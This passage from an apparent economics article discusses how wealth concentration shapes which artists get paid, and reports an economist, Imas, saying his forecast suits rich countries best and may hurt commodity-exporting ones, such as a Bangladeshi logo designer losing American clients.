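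Who buys art also affects which artists get paid. A hundred households spending £1,000 each might keep several local painters in work, while one household with £80,200 might spend it all on a painting by an artist who died decades ago.

Imas says his forecast applies best to rich countries and is more worrying for countries that make commodities for them. A designer in Bangladesh who used to sell logos to American clients can't easily offer them a live performance or a portrait sitting. As the clients get richer, they may spend more on art made in person, but they are likely to buy most of it close to home.
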